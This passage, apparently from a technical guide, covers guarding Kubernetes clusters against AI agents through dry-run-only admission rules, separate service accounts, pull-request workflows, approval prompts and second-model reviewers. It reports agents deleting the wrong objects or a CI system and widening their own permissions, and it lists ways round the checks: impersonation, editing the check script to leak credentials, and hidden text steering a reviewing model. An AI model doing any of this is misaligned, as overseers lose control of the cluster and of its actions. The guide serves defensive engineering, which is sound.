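This protection depends entirely on one rule matching the agent's identity. The rule doesn't apply if the agent runs in an engineer's terminal with the engineer's credentials, and an agent whose role includes the "impersonate" permission can avoid it by acting as another user. The rule also admits any request marked as a dry-run, including one that a faulty extension API server would carry out as a real change. The main API server forwards requests for resource types handled by extension servers before its own admission stage, so the rule covers those types only if the extension server evaluates policies too.

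A team can't test this rule with a dry-run, since the rule lets dry-runs through. The team has to attempt a harmless real write under the agent's identity, such as adding an annotation to the checkout Deployment itself (annotating its Pod template would restart the Pods), and check that the write fails.

Käldström's proposal, conditional authorization, could eventually replace the pair of rules with one. The authorizer, which decides whether to allow a request, could allow it subject to conditions that the API server would check during admission. Conditions can refer to the request's options, including the dry-run setting, so an authorizer could grant "patch Deployments, but only as a dry-run". The agent would see that condition when it checks its permissions. The draft documentation for version 1.37 lists the feature as alpha and off by default. RBAC doesn't produce such conditions, so a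 team would also have to run an external authorizer.

### The agent proposes a commit

An agent can also work without write access to the cluster. It edits the manifests in Git and opens a pull request, an automated check attaches a preview, and a tool such as Flux or Argo CD applies the files after somebody merges them. Tuist, a company that makes tools for app developers, works this way. Its agents can read the cluster, but every write returns error 403. One of its pull requests changes a component that rolls out to the staging, canary and production clusters in turn after a merge to the main branch.

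This takes longer than a direct patch, because even a one-line fix has to wait for the check, the merge and the deployment tool. It also doesn't cover operations that have no file in Git, such as deleting a failed Job.

The harder problem is that the check has to run on a proposal nobody has approved yet. In an issue on the Kubernetes tracker, a user wanted to validate pull requests in an environment that, for security reasons, had no cluster credentials. The answer was that even a client-side dry-run needs cluster access.

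Some tools need less access. argocd-diff-preview, which shows on a pull request how the generated manifests would change, can run with an Argo CD installation that has no access to the destination namespaces. However, it only compares generated manifests with each other, so its diff leaves out the live object, the defaults and any changes made by webhooks. A similar view misled InfluxData's reviewers.

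A check that uses server-side dry-run needs write credentials. If the pipeline runs the check's script from the agent's branch, the agent can edit the script to print the credentials or drop the dry-run flag. The pipeline should therefore take the script from the main branch and treat the agent's files only as data.

Merging is the other weak point, because it now amounts to permission to change the cluster. The agent's account must not be able to merge or push to the main branch, as the agent at Blended Labs could. Permissions are also often stored in the same repository as everything else, so a pull request can change them. Tuist's pull request, labelled "Generated with Claude Code", widened the read-only role so that it could also see who has which permissions. Tuist gave sensible reasons, and the role still excluded Secrets, but a similar pull request could add "patch" to an agent's role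 with an equally short diff. Requiring a named person to approve any change to roles, bindings or admission policies would deal with this.

### Three identities for the shop

The arrangements work better together, because each can cover a weakness in another. The shop could use three service accounts:

| Service account | Used by | Verbs in the shop namespace | Dry-run-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
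| shop-agent | The model | get, list, watch | Not needed |
| shop-preview | The program or pipeline that runs previews | get, list, create, patch, delete | Yes |
| shop-executor | The program that runs approved changes | The same | No |

The admission rule above then names shop-preview instead of shop-agent. If code in an unreviewed pull request steals the preview credentials, the thief can send dry-runs but can't change the shop. If somebody deletes the binding by mistake, the model still has only read access. Neither account should have any permission on Secrets, so a person has to check changes to passwords another way.

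shop-preview and shop-executor should have the same write permissions, because the dry-run checks the permissions of whichever identity sends it. If shop-executor lacks "patch" on Services, a preview under shop-preview will pass and the approved change will fail. Admission rules that treat users differently cause the same trouble. The executor can catch both by repeating the dry-run under its own identity just before the real request, which the hash procedure already requires.

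## Who reviews the preview

The shop's executor runs any approved request, so how well approval protects the shop depends on the review. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to "remove the checkout copy from last week's test". Two Deployments are called checkout, one in shop and one in shop-test, and the agent picks the one in shop. The dry-run succeeds, and the deletion inventory correctly lists the two ReplicaSets and three Pods that would be deleted. Approving the request would take the shop offline even though the whole preview is accurate.

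Five kinds of reviewer could look at this preview:

| Reviewer | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Errors from the API server, edits it didn't intend | A target that it guessed |
| A person at an approval prompt | A request that contradicts what they just asked for | Old values, if the prompt has no diff, and most things late in a long session |
| A person reading a pull request | Faults in the files, with time to ask a colleague | The live state of the cluster, and changes that involve no file |
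| A second model | Actions that nobody asked for, at any hour | Whether a vague request covers this action |
| Fixed rules | Every case of a fault that somebody wrote down | Everything else, including an allowed change to the wrong object |

### The agent

An agent should read its own preview first, so that it can fix mistakes such as an accidentally dropped memory limit before anyone else spends time on them. But it is a poor judge of whether it chose the right object, because it reads the preview with the same assumption it made when writing the request.

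*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents choose wrongly when an instruction is vague. Its benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 families of operations tasks, such as restarting a development Deployment or deleting a crashing Pod. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, for 2,208 prompts in total. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, but the versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how exactly they identify the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared production one.

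Ji and colleagues tested five agent configurations in containers, with no confirmation step and a mock kubectl in place of a real cluster. Three configurations ran Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode, an open-source program that gives a model its tools. The other two ran Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in Codex. Two of the three models are small, and newer models have overtaken all three, so the error rates are weak evidence of how the best agents of late 2026 perform. The differences between kinds of instruction are more useful.

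When the agents acted, they touched a wrong object or did more than the task needed in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the configuration. (The abstract gives this range for all runs. If the runs in which the agent held back count too, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%.) The vaguer the target, the worse they did:

| Instruction | Right action and nothing more | Wrong target | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
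| Names one exact target | 67.9% | 9.6% | 31.4% |
| Vaguest reference, such as "the old one" | 8.6% | 75.1% | 87.0% |

(These are shares of the runs in which an agent acted. A run can count in both of the last two columns.)

Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have reached shared production systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). A team therefore can't expect an agent to ask more often when more is at risk, so the agent's tool has to determine from the request itself when the agent should ask.

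How often an agent asked the user a question depended on the model and the program it ran in. Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it often stopped after an analysis or a dry-run without asking anything. Ji and colleagues recommend giving agents an explicit tool for asking questions and keeping a person involved in changes to deployments, traffic and capacity.

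UnderspecBench doesn't test whether a preview would have prevented these mistakes, because the agents didn't have to produce one. Judging by the logs, a preview probably wouldn't have helped much. The agents inferred a plausible object from what they could see and acted on it, so a diff of that object would have looked correct to them. It would also look correct to a human reviewer, unless the target appeared next to the original request.

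An ordinary search would help with the checkout copy. If another namespace contains an object of the same type and name, the agent's tool can list both and ask the engineer to choose.

### A person at an approval prompt

kagent is an open-source project whose agents run inside the cluster and are themselves Kubernetes objects. Each agent's definition lists its tools, and a second list, requireApproval, names the ones that need a person's consent. The example agent in kagent's tutorial has eight tools. Five only read and run at once, while the ones that apply, patch and delete wait for approval.

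According to kagent, the reviewer sees the tool's name, its arguments (including the full manifest for an apply), and two buttons, Approve and Reject. Its description of the prompt doesn't mention a diff. For the checkout manifest that started from a test file, the reviewer would see "replicas: 1" without learning that the live value is 3. They would have no sign of the deleted memory limit, because the manifest doesn't contain one. For a deletion, the arguments would be little more than a type, a name and a namespace.

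The prompt lets a person who rejects a change type a reason, which goes back to the model. This feature is useful and easy to copy. In kagent's example, the user rejects the deletion of a ConfigMap because they want to keep it, and the agent leaves it in place.

The list itself is riskier, because any tool not on it runs without approval. If the shop later gives its agent a tool for running commands inside containers and forgets to add it to the list, the agent can delete rows from orders-db without anyone approving it. Listing the tools that may run without approval would be safer, since a forgotten tool would then cause an extra prompt.

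KubeIntellect's *AI-Powered Kubernetes Debugging & Management* describes an agent that attaches a dry-run diff to each proposed fix before asking for approval, which is an improvement on a bare manifest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Similarly, "kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml" doesn't show what will change in the cluster.

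A developer's small test shows how easy it is to overrate an approval step. In *Can An AI Agent Debug Kubernetes?*, Billey (2026) broke a local cluster in five ways, including a wrong image tag and a shopping-cart database scaled to zero. Billey told kubectl-ai, a command-line agent from Google, to find the cause and propose a fix, adding "Do not modify anything". It explained its reasoning step by step and proposed a fix, and Billey mentions no change to the cluster. Another agent, kagent, also proposed fixes and applied them once Billey had approved them.

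Billey had planted the faults and so could recognise a correct repair at once. An engineer who gets the same prompt at four in the morning doesn't know the cause, and may approve the fix because the agent's explanation is the only one available. Billey still wouldn't install kagent on a client's cluster, even with read-only access.

### What a 93% approval rate means

Users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the figure as a sign that people stop paying attention.

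Careful review would explain the figure equally well. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, such as running tests or installing a known package. If 93 of every 100 proposals are sound, perfectly careful users would also approve 93%. The approval rate can't distinguish careful from careless review without a count of the bad proposals.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks with the agent. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, by which point the overall approval rate had reached 97%.

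This is strong evidence of inattention, but it has limits. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with no production system at risk, and an engineer asked to delete their own company's orders would probably look more carefully. Anthropic was also arguing for a product feature that replaces these prompts.

The same article reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. The comparison with commands is imperfect because plans leave more room for disagreement. Still, the figure suggests that people do review when they get one readable proposal instead of a long series of commands.

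Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). About half said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes. Of these, 61% said they often approve at least one kind of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Among developers who knew of a security incident, 70% said they often approve actions without a close look, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one.

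Inspecting diffs was one of the few habits associated with closer attention. Developers who did so were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to infrastructure and production settings without scrutiny. Wu and colleagues can't show that inspecting diffs caused this, since careful developers may be more inclined to inspect them. All the answers are also self-reported.

There is a good case for prompting the reviewer rarely and showing more in each prompt. Few of the agents' tool calls in SREGym were kubectl writes, so prompting only for those instead of for every call would cut interruptions by about 90%, although prompts for "kubectl exec" would add some back.

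### A person reading a pull request

HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes the company's move from giving agents direct access to using pull requests. The author gave Claude Code kubectl access to the production cluster while waiting for a flight to take off, and nobody was reviewing its changes. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted Drone, the system that builds and tests the company's code. The author spent half the flight rebuilding it. The account doesn't include the request or the command, so it isn't clear which preview would have revealed the mistake.

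HelixML then took kubectl away from its agent, which now reads the company's Git repository and opens pull requests. A person merges them, and Flux applies the result. The first real case was an alert at 4am that Drone's 8 GiB volume had only 8.5% of its space left. The agent checked in the storage system's documentation that the volume could grow while in use, then changed one line, from 8Gi to 20Gi. It also warned that Helm might not resize an existing claim and included a command to run in that case. The author merged the change, and the volume grew without a restart.

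The number of changed lines is a poor guide to how long a review should take. HelixML says that reviewing a one-line diff takes ten seconds. That is enough time to review an edit that enlarges a volume, but the edit that leaves the checkout Service without Pods is also one line, and so is the Karpenter edit that replaces machines.

The company plans to merge such changes automatically once the agent has handled about 50 of them, provided the pull request changes only the volume size. This is a sensible candidate for a fixed rule, but the rule needs an upper limit on the size. Kubernetes lets a claim grow but not shrink, so if the agent typed 2000Gi, reverting the commit wouldn't shrink the disk.

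Other agents' pull requests are rarely so short. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) studied 349,156 pull requests that changed infrastructure files, mostly for Terraform, which creates cloud resources from text files. They call agent work "disclosed" if an agent account opened the pull request or an agent signature marks it, and "silent" if a developer or a bot opened the pull request but the commits contain traces of an agent.

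| Author | Median size | Merged | Compared with people in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71 lines in 4 files | 78.9% | – |
| Silent agents | 302 lines in 8 files | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Disclosed agents | 247 lines in 7 files | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |

Silent agents had a high merge rate mostly because people used them in repositories that merge nearly everything. Within a given repository, maintainers were somewhat less willing to merge agents' work. It is unclear whether they were catching faults, because only 2.8% (silent) and 6.4% (disclosed) of the agents' refused pull requests were explicit rejections by a maintainer, and most of the rest had no stated reason.

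Removals are the main worry, because about 28% of those made by the agents might destroy something that holds data, as might 25% of the agents' migrations to another platform or tool. Maintainers merged silent agents' removals about as often as those written by people. Many of these deletions were surely intended. Barrak and colleagues also call their label for destructive changes tentative, because their validation sample contained only three examples. But a reviewer reading 300 lines in eight files could easily miss the one block whose removal deletes a database. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large or multi-file changes from agents difficult to review.

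None of these studies tested whether reviewers notice a fault planted in an infrastructure diff. Anthropic planted commands, and Barrak and colleagues counted merges. There is still little data on how well people review a diff like the one for checkout.

Unlike a prompt, a pull request lets the organization require approval from the team that owns the object, whose members know what depends on it. The engineer who made the request can best judge whether the agent understood it, so both that engineer and the owning team should review a deletion.

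### A second model

Claude Code's auto mode replaces the person with another model, which decides whether each risky action may run. This model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewing model to approve an action. It also withholds the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could have hidden instructions.

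In Anthropic's experiment with the planted commands, the second model blocked 89% and the testers 13.6%. The model missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, so adding a distracted person after the model contributes almost nothing.

The second model does worse on the mistakes that agents really make. Anthropic collected 52 cases in which its own agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the model let 17% of them through. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, which is an acceptable rate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise overwriting a branch's history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent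 Overreach?* (2026) cites a similar finding from another benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

The same gap applies to the checkout copy. The engineer did ask to delete a Deployment called checkout, and a model that sees only the messages and the command can't tell that there are two. Anthropic's incident log describes a similar case. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic says auto mode should block this because the user never named that job.

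Because this design withholds tool output, including dry-run results, the second model would judge "kubectl apply -f checkout.yaml" without seeing the diff. Anthropic has already made an exception for Git by showing the model the repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work. A Kubernetes tool could also show it the target, the number of Pods and the reclaim policies. The tool should pass on only short facts that it has computed itself, because labels and annotations can contain text written to influence a model.

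Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its experiment shows that this advice depends on the person reading carefully, which is unlikely after 50 prompts.

### Fixed rules

Admission policies and ARBITER's validator enforce rules, which catch the last violation of the day as reliably as the first. But neither can detect whether the agent chose the object the engineer meant. For example, deleting checkout in shop breaks none of the shop's three rules.

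A team can have a rule check part of the engineer's intent by collecting that part as data. If the engineer has to pick a namespace from a list when making the request, the tool can refuse any change outside it. Choosing "shop-test" would have stopped the wrong deletion even if no one had noticed it. The engineer has to fill in the field, which takes a few seconds, because an agent would enter the namespace it had already guessed.

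### What a reviewable preview contains

For the checkout copy, the tool could produce this:

```
REQUEST (the engineer's own words)
  "Remove the checkout copy from last week's test."

TARGET
  DELETE Deployment checkout, namespace shop, cluster production
  Created 14 months ago. Service checkout sends traffic to its Pods.
  Same name elsewhere: Deployment checkout, namespace shop-test

REASON (written by the agent)
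  The test is over, so this Deployment is no longer needed.

DIFF
  None: the request removes the whole object.

POLICY VERDICTS
  Dry-run accepted. No rule covers deleting a Deployment.

WOULD ALSO GO
  2 ReplicaSets, 3 Pods. No storage claims.

NOT CHECKED
  What controllers do after the deletion
  Programs in other namespaces that use checkout's address
```

A reviewer can now see the mistake in the first five lines and reject the change without reading further. An object created 14 months ago can't be a copy from last week, and the Service line shows that the object is in use.

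Ordinary code should write everything except the reason, which only the agent can supply. The heading marks the reason as the agent's, because a fluent explanation can persuade a tired reader to accept a bad change. As a similar precaution, the permission prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* describe the action without recommending approval.

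The line about policy verdicts shows whether a change passed a rule or no rule examined it. To write this line, the tool compares the request's type and operation with the policies in force, so it needs permission to read those policies.

Tools leave out the last part most often. It should change with each request. For an edit to a NodePool, it would include a warning that Karpenter may replace machines. If shop-preview couldn't list some types of object, it would include those types too. If the same two sentences appear under every preview, people will soon stop reading them.

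When a change fixes something broken, the reviewer also needs evidence of the problem. Nadav Erell, who runs the Kubernetes company Skyhook, makes this point in KubeFM's *The Missing Interface for Kubernetes AI Agents*. Erell wants a pull request to contain the diff of the generated manifests, because the cluster receives those rather than the source files. It should also show what was broken and what should happen after the merge, such as a certain application becoming healthy. A program can later compare that prediction with what happened. By default, Kubernetes deletes its event records after an hour, so an agent that finds no errors may just have looked too late.

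Some tools already combine several of these parts. kubemend, a small project that describes itself as not ready for production, proposes fixes only as pull requests. Before it asks for approval, it generates the manifests, checks them against Kyverno policies, compares them with the live objects, and checks the scope of the change and the remaining quota. It has no write credentials for the cluster, so its comparison can't use a server-side dry-run.

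### Reviewing after the change

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should often review an agent's work after it has run, because judging a result is usually easier than reading code or commands. To make this safe, they propose an undo for every action that allows one and "damage confinement" for the rest, which means limiting in advance what the agent can reach.

The GoEx system can undo database changes in two ways. A language model can write a reverse operation, which GoEx tests on a small containerized imitation of the database. GoEx can also hold the transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back, which is reliable because the database guarantees the rollback. For calls to other services, GoEx records whether each reverse operation worked, on the principle that the model may be wrong at most once.

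For Kubernetes, this has the same strengths and weaknesses as the controller that takes a snapshot, watches the change and reverts it. It also helps human reviewers, who can see that the checkout Service has no Pods behind it even if they don't know how selectors work.

But "wrong at most once" is not safe enough for the disks behind orders-db. Patil and colleagues accept that checking beforehand is sometimes better. They name Kubernetes' dry-run as a model for services that agents use, because it lets a person approve a result before it takes effect.

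A team can often put a reversible step and a waiting period before an irreversible change. To remove the checkout copy, the agent would scale it to zero, wait a day, and delete it if nobody complains. This resembles GoEx's open transaction, with the deletion as the commit.

It would also have exposed the wrong target. The shop's replica rule covers scaling but not deletions, and it applies only in the shop namespace. A dry-run that scales checkout to zero passes in shop-test but fails in shop, with the message that Deployments there need at least two replicas.
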